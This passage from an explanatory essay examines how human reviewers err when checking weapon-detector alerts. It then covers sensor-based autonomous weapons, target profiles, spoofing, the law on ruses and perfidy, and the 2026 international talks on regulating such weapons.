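Some signs are much harder to suppress because the attack requires them. A boat has to reach the dock, and an assailant has to strike or shoot. An attacker can only postpone these acts, as the simulated boats did when they turned at the last moment. The defender therefore has to choose between acting on early signs, which an attacker can easily leave out, and waiting for the signs that are hardest to fake, which tend to come late.

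The video detector described in *PARSEE-VAD* (2026) deliberately avoids inferring intent. It asks a vision-language model whether people are hitting, pushing, grabbing or restraining one another. The instructions tell the model not to judge whether the scene is "suspicious, dangerous, or criminal", and not to infer a fight from running, pointing or arguing. This narrow question should produce fewer false alarms about people who merely look agitated, and a guard can check the answer against the picture. The detector still cannot distinguish an assault from friends wrestling, and it would not flag someone who draws a gun without touching anybody.

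## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Vendors, school districts and defence ministries all rely on people to catch the software's errors. The guard at the imaginary site confirmed 98% of real alerts and only 1% of false ones, but those figures were invented, and experiments suggest that real reviewers are less accurate.

### Telling a gun from a tool

In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne tested whether seeing a face changes how people identify the next object. *The Weapons Identification Task* describes the standard version, in which a Black or white face appears for 200 milliseconds and a gun or hand tool replaces it for another 200. A pattern then covers the object until the participant answers "gun" or "tool". Payne's participants identified guns faster and tools more slowly after a Black face than after a white one. When they had to hurry, they also mistook tools for guns more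 often after a Black face, according to *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*.

A later experiment, *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets*, found the same pattern. Its statistical model implies that a typical participant mistook about 13% of tools for guns after a Black face and about 10% after a white one. Participants also mistook fewer guns for tools after a Black face, so Black faces made them readier to answer "gun" without making them better at telling guns from tools.

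In 2002, Joshua Correll and colleagues used a video game to test decisions to shoot. A person appears in a street scene holding a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and the player presses "shoot" or "don't shoot". With 630 milliseconds to answer, players shot more unarmed Black people than unarmed white people. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* explains that with 850 milliseconds, the bias showed mainly in speed. Players were quicker to shoot armed people who were Black than those who were white, and slower to press "don't shoot" when an unarmed person was Black.

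Later versions found a bias, but in different places. *Pulling away from the trigger*, a large study, found no racial difference for unarmed people, but its participants more often failed to shoot armed white people than armed Black people. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* tested police officers and civilians with pictures of Arab and white men. Participants were slightly faster and more accurate when the armed man was Arab than when he was white.

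The face is a superficial cue in these tasks, and people used it much as the two-cue detector used posture. Every picture showed the object, so the mistakes were recognition errors. Someone reviewing an alert at a desk has far longer than 850 milliseconds, so the results apply better to officers who arrive with guns drawn.

### Missing what is in plain view

A reviewer may also fail to notice the threat. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) asked 171 people to watch a simulated security camera feed and describe anything suspicious aloud. About half were infantry soldiers whose duties included monitoring such cameras. The footage lasted 2 or 43 minutes and ended with a staged quarrel, an apparent drug deal and the theft of a bicycle. During this scene, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. She either left a parcel on the ground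 or wore a pirate costume with a parrot on her shoulder.

Two-thirds of the participants missed her. The pirate was missed by 79% and the parcel by 55%, although a parcel left in a public place is just what a guard should report. The soldiers did no better than the civilians. Poor memory does not explain the result, because participants' descriptions while watching showed a similar pattern. In a pilot test, all 20 people who knew what to look for saw her.

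The scene was designed to hold people's attention elsewhere, so two-thirds is not an estimate of how often guards miss parcels. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites similar lapses in a simulated traffic stop, where 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard.

These findings support the vendors' argument that software should check the footage first. A detector processes the whole frame even when the bicycle thief would hold a guard's attention, and its alerts show the guard where to look, which was all the help the pilot viewers needed.

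### Why people miss rare threats

People are more likely to miss real weapons because such weapons are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search artificial images of luggage for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people who seldom find a target look at fewer objects before giving up and demand stronger evidence before answering "present". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds a simpler explanation for missed targets, that pressing "absent" becomes a physical habit.

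Demanding stronger evidence is partly rational. Let *p* be the share of pictures that show a threat, and let *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) again be the shares of threats and harmless cases that produce the picture *x*. If a miss is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to answer "threat" when

*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) > (1 − *p*)/(*cp*).

For a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible (*c* = 1), the evidence has to favour a threat by more than 1 to 1 when half the pictures show one, and by more than 99 to 1 when one in a hundred does. Such a reviewer will therefore miss a larger share of threats as they become rarer. For a gun at a school, *c* should be very large, but a reviewer who sees harmless pictures every day gets no reminder of that from them.

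Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and TSA officers, and calls it stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower answers and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. Inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether they had been right reduced the effect, but also increased false alarms.

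Airports use a related method, inserting stored images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. Together with undercover tests, this raises the share of apparent threats to about 2–4% (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*). That is still low enough for the effect to appear.

Software filtering makes threats less rare for the reviewer, but they can still be rare enough to miss. At the imaginary site, one alert in 1,050 was real, so a guard who checked ten a day would see a real weapon about once in 105 days. If the guard missed 30% of them, as Wolfe's volunteers did even though their targets were much more common, the whole system would catch about two-thirds of weapons instead of 93%. This estimate may be too pessimistic because an alert marks the object, so the guard doesn't have to search for it, but the guard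 would still be used to dismissing alerts.

### Inspectors and software on the same bags

A comparison of inspectors and software on real X-ray images allows a better estimate. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (2025) reports the decisions of security inspectors and a detection model on 33,819 images, with an expert ruling on which were right. The expert judged that 8,627 of the bags should have been rejected. The counts give these results for four possible rules:

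| Reject a bag if | Prohibited items caught | Harmless bags rejected |
|---|---|---|
| the inspector rejects it | 90% | 5% |
| the model rejects it | 96% | 20% |
| both reject it | 86% | 2% |
| either rejects it | 100% | 23% |

The third rule is the filter that gun-detection vendors describe. The inspectors had rejected 90% of the model's false alarms and 10% of its correct ones. At those rates, the imaginary site would have about one false alarm a day instead of one every ten days, and the system would catch about 85% of weapons.

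About a quarter of these bags contained something prohibited, so inspectors who rarely see a real threat might do worse. The 100% in the last row means only that the expert identified no item that both had missed.

Inspectors were also less accurate on the harmless bags that most needed a second opinion, which were those the model had wrongly rejected. They wrongly rejected 9.7% of these, compared with 3.7% of the harmless bags that the model had cleared. Either some harmless bags are hard for both people and software to classify, or the model's verdict influenced the inspectors.

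### When the machine has already answered

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert, or to do nothing because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

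Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people too trusting.

A simpler explanation for some of the switching is that participants were guessing. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the experiment is a better measure of willingness to follow advice than of failure to notice a mistake.

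*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who got 77% of the practice rounds right. On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as skill. The cadets' training may have helped, as the team suggests, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

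In the same experiment, both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably far too high. The number of trials used to calculate it matches the total for all easy rounds with AI advice, which would include rounds where the advice merely confirmed the participant's answer. Participants who were right from the start and kept their answer would then be counted as rejecting the advice.

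*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Its 135 participants briefly saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They were then shown one of the images unmarked and had to recall whether it contained enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When it agreed, their confidence rose by 16 points, although the agreement carried no information.

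Participants could not look at the mark again, and nobody told them that the robot's answers were random, so it was reasonable to trust the robot as a second source of information. A reviewer who can still see the picture is better placed to disagree.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). These participants, by contrast, were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many bystanders might die. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) adds that more detailed information removed the difference and that the team found no automation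 bias.

This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But the result concerns willingness to approve strikes, which is different from the ability to spot a wrong target. Approval also increased when more detail was given, but that doesn't show that decisions improved. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that, in a visual search task, a more transparent aid led to more false alarms when the aid was right 33% or 66% of the time, and made no difference when it was right 83% of the time.

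### Alarms in the wrong place

Huegli and colleagues ran the most realistic of these experiments, with professional screeners at an international airport. The 99 screeners included in the analysis searched X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives while simulated software drew red frames around possible explosives. Some screeners saw false frames only on bags without a threat, while others saw some or all of them on harmless parts of bags that held a gun or knife elsewhere.

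Misplaced frames raised the share of knives that screeners missed by about 8 percentage points. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less clear. Screeners recognised most of the false frames, so they were not simply obeying the software. They probably stopped searching too soon because checking the frame used up their attention.

The experiment also shows that people can catch bombs the software misses. The software marked only 75% of the bombs, but the screeners found 90–93%, so they must have found well over half of the unmarked ones. They could do this because they looked at every bag. Officers who see only the bags that raise an alarm, as with the newest airport software, can't catch what the software misses.

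Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every bag that triggers an alarm a second time, by hand or with a test for traces of explosives, instead of letting a screener dismiss the alarm based on the X-ray image. A hand search can settle cases that remain unclear from the image. They also want screeners to keep inspecting the images.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The US Navy's investigation supports at least a narrower claim, that the system correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members misread the data and reported it descending.

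During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths partly to failures in the system's automatic tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame the established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings, which favoured the system's output even though people were present.

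Trusting the machine over the crew might have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, but it would not have saved the two jets shot down by Patriots. A rule of trusting the crew would have failed to protect the airliner. Both crews needed a way to find out whether they or the machine was wrong. The Vincennes crew could have checked the recorded altitude. The Patriot crews had a harder task, because a radar track alone does not show whose aircraft it is and the equipment meant to identify it had failed, so an operator looking at the same display lacked that information too.

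### What a reviewer needs

More time prevents some errors but not others. In the shooting game, an extra fifth of a second turned many wrong shots into slow decisions, but forcing people to answer more slowly did not help them find rare targets. Press reports claimed that Israeli operators approved targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts were probably wrong and that commanders had chosen the level of confidence they would accept.

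Reviewers also need information that the detector did not have. If they see only the same image, they may correct a recognition error, as they did with the bag of crisps but apparently not with the clarinet. They cannot supply information that is missing from the image, but a second camera or a call to the front desk might.

How the software presents its answer affects the reviewer's independence too. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* compared two ways of helping people check whether two photographs showed the same person. A plain verdict from the software made people more likely to answer "match" and so to miss impostors, while a similarity score did not have a strong effect of this kind. For gun alerts, a reviewer could judge the picture and record that judgement before seeing the label. But the reviewer would already know that the software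 suspected a gun, unless the system mixed in some pictures that had raised no alarm.

Third, reviewers need the authority to stop the response. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is wrong, and suffer no career penalty for slowing things down. The reviewers at Kenwood could cancel the alert but not stop the people already acting on it.

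An operator can check most of this by mixing staged alerts into the daily stream, some with real or replica guns and some with harmless objects, and recording what reviewers decide and whether the response stops. This would give the school its own values for *r* and *s*, and let reviewers see guns more often. It would probably also lead them to confirm more false alarms, and the operator would have to keep the staged alerts from reaching the police.

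## What follows for weapons that choose targets by sensor

A reviewer can correct a detector's mistake only by checking the image before anything irreversible happens. Some weapons omit this check. Once a person activates them, they strike whatever matches a stored target description, at a time and place the person did not choose, so nobody can correct a false match before the strike.

### Target profiles

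The stored description is a target profile, the set of sensor conditions under which a weapon will apply force. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, set out the idea in a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes. Moyes distinguished weapons that apply force to a "where and when", such as a shell fired at a chosen place and moment, from weapons that apply it to a "what", such as a mine that explodes when its sensor registers a chosen kind of object.

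The profile that triggers a weapon can be much broader than the intended target, as mines show. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kg, so a child or a sheep can set it off as well as an enemy soldier. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kg. Fewer things weigh that much, so its profile is narrower, but it still includes a farmer's tractor. Other weapons respond to the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle, or to the radar signature of a missile.

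According to Moyes, a narrow target profile may miss real targets whose sensor data do not quite fit it. A crude profile will match things the user did not mean to attack, so the user needs tighter control over where the weapon operates. Schools face the same trade-off when they set a detector's threshold, though a false match there is rarely fatal.

A weapon's target profile, the set of things that will trigger it, is hard to inspect when the weapon uses a trained detector. Anyone can work out what will compress a 10 kg spring, but a neural network's profile consists of every image that scores above its threshold, and nobody can list those images. The Marines who somersaulted past a sensor were in plain view but fell outside such a profile.

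Spoofing exploits the difference between a weapon's target profile and its intended targets. Hiding stops a real target from matching the profile, while a decoy makes a worthless object match it. A disguise gives a real target an appearance that the designers left out of the profile because civilians share it.

Many armed drones that carry detectors are not autonomous weapons in the sense that lawyers usually discuss. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. The definition excludes software that only locks on to a target a person has already chosen. It would cover a drone that searched a road for trucks and hit the first match, but not a Ukrainian drone whose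 operator approves the target.

The boundary is easier to define than to apply during a flight. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and in that time the people in the approved vehicle could climb out and surrender.

### Which objects a weapon may attack

Under the principle of distinction, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, presumes that an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house, is civilian if there is doubt.

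The ICRC argues that because the law binds people, the person who activates the weapon must judge whether the attack is lawful. That person does not know what will trigger a strike, or when or where, and so must be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC concludes that this is realistic only for targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike.

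Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars meet that condition because they are military by nature. Other objects, such as a hotel that houses troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. A civilian vehicle that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does so. Purpose is even harder to determine because it depends on what the enemy intends to do with the object. A profile made of shape, heat and speed contains none of these facts, so a weapon that relies on it lacks the information needed to tell whether such objects are lawful targets.

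The argument is convincing for the borrowed vehicle, but an object with a stable legal status does not always have a distinctive appearance. The ICRC observes that an enemy submarine's signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's. An army lorry, however, can belong to the armed forces all year and still look much like a civilian one. The ICRC considers that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The user therefore has to know what else in the area the sensor might match, even when the intended target is military by nature.

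### Why time and place matter as much as accuracy

Suppose that a weapon watches a road on which *m* army trucks and *n* civilian vehicles pass each hour. If its detector matches a share *d* of the army trucks and a share *f* of the civilian vehicles, then

share of matches that are civilian = *fn* / (*dm* + *fn*).

With 2 army trucks and 200 civilian vehicles an hour, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-match rate produces an average of 1.8 correct matches and 2 false ones an hour. If the weapon strikes the first match, it has about a 53% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Reducing the false-match rate to 0.1% would lower that chance to 10%. Using the weapon only where no civilians are present would lower it to zero, even with a 1% false-match rate.

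This explains why the ICRC wants limits on the duration, area and number of strikes, and wants states to use these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The limits reduce *n*, which the user can often control, while *f* depends partly on what the enemy does. The limits also leave less time for circumstances to change.

According to the ICRC, most armed forces already work this way. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene. Good results from a ship's defences against incoming missiles are therefore weak evidence of how well a drone would perform when targeting trucks near a town, where *n* is large and drivers have a strong reason to change how their trucks look.

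### People whose status changes in seconds

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and that can depend on motive. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection if the aim is to help the other side but not if it is to sell them, and a camera would record the same theft in either case.

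A combatant can gain protection just as quickly by surrendering or by being too badly hurt to fight. The ICRC points out that the law has no single agreed signal of surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. This weakens Wood's suggestion that machines could rely on recognised signals, but perhaps not by much, since a weapon could hold its fire under either reading. The wounded are a harder case because they may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help.

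Some of the ICRC's examples are recognition errors that better software might avoid. One compares a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands with a soldier about to shoulder a rifle and fire. The two could look alike in one frame, but a few seconds of clear video would usually distinguish them. The ICRC asserts that only humans can reliably judge such context, but its paper reports no tests of humans or machines. In the video game experiments, people under time pressure also shot unarmed targets.

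Better software would not reveal the thief's motive, or a soldier's surrender that happened out of the sensor's view a minute before the weapon arrived. The consequences also grow with the number of weapons. The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and the ICRC argues that a swarm unable to recognise surrender or injury could breach that rule, because it would keep striking people who had stopped fighting.

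Allowing these weapons to target only objects does not entirely remove the risk of attacking people who are surrendering. A tank crew can surrender, and a weapon that detects only the tank's shape and heat may register no change when they do.

### Ruses and perfidy

Additional Protocol I allows ruses, such as camouflage and decoys, which mislead an enemy without exploiting the legal protection given to certain people. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that belief. Examples of perfidy include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian in order to attack.

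Striped trucks and wooden rocket launchers are ruses. They cause recognition errors, and the side that owns the detector usually suffers the immediate loss, by missing a truck or wasting a missile. A gunman who dresses as a farmer to get close to soldiers and shoot them commits perfidy. His deception relies on information missing from the picture, since the clothes may be real and "civilian" is the best label for what the detector can see.

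The legal distinction does not exactly match which targets are hard for a detector to identify. An army may lawfully requisition a civilian lorry and carry ammunition in it. The lorry is a military objective while it carries the ammunition, and if nobody uses its civilian appearance to get close and attack, there is no perfidy. But on camera it looks the same as any other lorry of that model.

It is also unclear how the rule applies when only software is deceived. The treaty refers to the confidence of an adversary, so if a computed pattern made a drone label a tank as a bus while no person was watching, it is debatable whether anyone's confidence was betrayed. Either way, the other side would probably learn to distrust the label "bus".

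### How disguise endangers real civilians

On the road with two army trucks an hour, the army could move one of the two loads into an ordinary lorry of the same model as 50 of the 200 civilian vehicles. If the weapon's profile stays the same, the weapon misses the disguised load. If the developers add the lorry to the profile, the profile also matches 50 civilian lorries for every disguised one. Better image recognition cannot change that ratio, because the lorries look the same in the picture.

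The attacker's commander can accept the misses, find other information, such as where the lorry loaded, or widen the target profile. Only the last shifts the danger to civilians. Commanders may be tempted to do it after the enemy has attacked successfully from a civilian vehicle, which is one reason the law treats perfidy so seriously.

Lawful camouflage can endanger civilians, since a detector retrained to ignore paint may label more civilian trucks as military. A decoy can also harm civilians if a missile aimed at it lands near a house. In that case, the side that placed the decoy and the side that fired the missile both have some responsibility.

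### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons, but only against objects that are military by nature and within limits on time, area and the presence of civilians. Users would have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off, or the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves.

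In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) put the two points about targets into treaty language. One clause would ban weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". The ban would cover a drone that searched for infantry and attacked without approval, because "infantry" is a class of persons. The other clause would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

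The wording follows the precedent of landmines. States first restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. In 1997 a large majority banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The comparison is apt for the target profile, because a mine triggered by any weight above 10 kg goes off under a child as well as a soldier. It is less apt for a camera that can distinguish a rifle from a walking stick, and a defender of autonomous weapons could fairly say that the mine ban condemned a very crude sensor.

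Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature prevents forces from responding to spoofing by adding ordinary lorries to the target profile. A disguise then makes the weapon miss instead of making it strike civilians. The military disadvantage is that an enemy can protect its loads from this type of weapon by carrying them in civilian vehicles. Forces could still attack those vehicles by other means after a person had checked what they were carrying.

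Restricting a weapon to tanks does not prevent recognition errors. If the detector mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, the driver is at risk even though the user intended to attack only tanks. That risk depends on how well the detector was tested before deployment and whether bulldozers are kept out of the area.

### States that think existing law is enough

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for further bans or restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons already offer large advantages that can reduce harmful effects, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. These remarks come from the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh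 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group on 4 September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, and that references to human control should not mean constant direct control at every phase. At the preparatory meeting, India warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but thought a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons did not join.

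The United States asked for more work on how existing rules apply and on when states should review modified weapons, and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice. The 2023 version of its Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons does not ban weapons that target people. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The testing requirement is directly relevant to spoofing and more specific than most of what states have agreed at the UN.

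Sensors could plausibly make attacks more discriminating. An unguided shell strikes whoever is at the chosen place when it lands, whereas a weapon with a detector could abort its attack if a bus was there instead of a tank. Moyes lists greater precision and the use of less force among the advantages armed forces see in such weapons. Even a mediocre detector might save lives if the alternative is shelling a village.

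However, Russia gave no figures for this benefit in its statement, and the comparison with a shell is generous. The rules on precautions require attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. The ICRC argues that these rules may require an attacker to use a different weapon if it would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce the harm. On that view, the drone should be compared with the best feasible weapon, which may be the same drone with an operator who approves each target.

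The two sides are closer on the law than they sound in their speeches. The ICRC believes its recommendations are based on existing rules, and that a rigorous legal review should already lead states to adopt many of them. It wants a treaty because states disagree about what those rules require. Singapore's objection is harder to answer, but the mine ban partly answers it. The ICRC says the ban has greatly reduced the number of victims, even though some military powers have been unwilling to give up their mines.

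### The 2026 negotiations

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had three years to draft elements of a possible agreement. Its last session ran from 31 August to 4 September, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The group adopted by consensus a report that describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that human control and judgement are needed to comply with the law.

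The definition bears directly on target profiles. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the group adopted the final version, its chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a system that picks objects within a class of targets chosen by people, but apparently not a weapon limited to a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves. A drone sent to find "tanks" would be covered, but one sent against a column that an officer had picked out on a map might not be.

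Late changes weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with ethical considerations and any mention of design and development. For spoofing, the loss of "predictability" and "reliability" matters most, because a weapon that an enemy can redirect with paint is neither predictable nor reliable. The July draft had already dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature, which was still in the December version, according to the ICRC.

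Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW, which is a majority of its members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal.

The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without agreeing to the formal negotiations on binding rules that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to a Reuters account in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument, as the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend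 talks on AI killer robots*.

The experts may recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and again demanded a ban on systems that directly target people. The new mandate is for the instrument itself rather than elements of one, but the consensus rule has not changed. Until at least 2028, the main legal safeguards against a spoofed weapon will probably be commanders' existing duties and states' domestic reviews.

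### What a weapons review would have to test

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to check whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon's normal or expected use would be lawful. Opponents in war can be expected to use deception, so a review that tests the weapon only against targets that make no attempt to deceive it would not cover normal use.

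Testing should begin with the civilian objects whose sensor readings are most similar to the target's. For a thermal or acoustic sensor, these may not be the objects that look most like the target to a person. The reviewer needs a false-match rate for each important type of object, since an average over thousands of small cars could hide a high rate for buses. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.1%, the reviewer needs about 3,000 varied, independent trials with no false match. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a weapon that encountered 1,000 civilian vehicles would have a 63% chance of at least one false match.

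When a military load is hidden in a genuine civilian lorry, no detector can identify it from the lorry alone, so a weapon that attacks the lorry in a test would probably attack other civilian lorries too. The review should therefore check that the weapon does not attack such vehicles, and should set conditions of use for places where the enemy is known to rely on them. Where a disguise is only partial, trials can measure how well the weapon's other sensors detect the target despite it.

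Trials with decoys should record how often the weapon makes a false match and what it does next. A drone that dives on a dummy in an empty field is merely lost, but the same dive beside a clinic could kill patients and staff. Trials should also test what the weapon does when it loses a target to camouflage. If it keeps searching and accepts the next-best match, a soldier's successful hiding could lead to a strike on someone else.

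Testing how a weapon responds to surrender requires staged trials with people, in which the weapon carries no explosive or the testers run its software on recorded video. Participants could drop their arms, raise their hands, wave cloths of several colours, lie still or crawl, at different distances and in poor light. The trials must measure whether the weapon stops in time, including the delay between the signal and the decision. The reviewer should also include crews leaving vehicles, even for a weapon meant to attack only objects. Failure would be a strong reason to forbid the weapon's use against people, though it would not always make the weapon unlawful.

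The last problem is that weapons change after deployment. The ICRC holds that a state must conduct a new review when a modification affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, which would include much retraining. Ukraine updates its battlefield data regularly, and RAND thought that a fix might take only days or weeks, so full field trials for every version are unrealistic. A state could test each new version on a fixed collection of images and reserve field trials for larger changes. The collection should include old deceptions, because the detectors in experiments by Bayer and colleagues lost some resistance to earlier patches as they learned to resist new ones. France and the United States both said in September that the group had not settled how to review modified systems.

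An enemy can also change the weapon's performance without anyone modifying the weapon. If its soldiers repaint their trucks or start using a popular civilian van, this may invalidate last year's test results. A rule that requires a new review only after a modification would not cover such changes. Commanders must still consider likely countermeasures before each attack, but they also need a way to learn that the old results no longer hold. The review could, for instance, require the force to compare recent footage with the test images every few weeks and to suspend autonomous use if the detector's scores on known army or civilian vehicles have shifted by more than an agreed amount.
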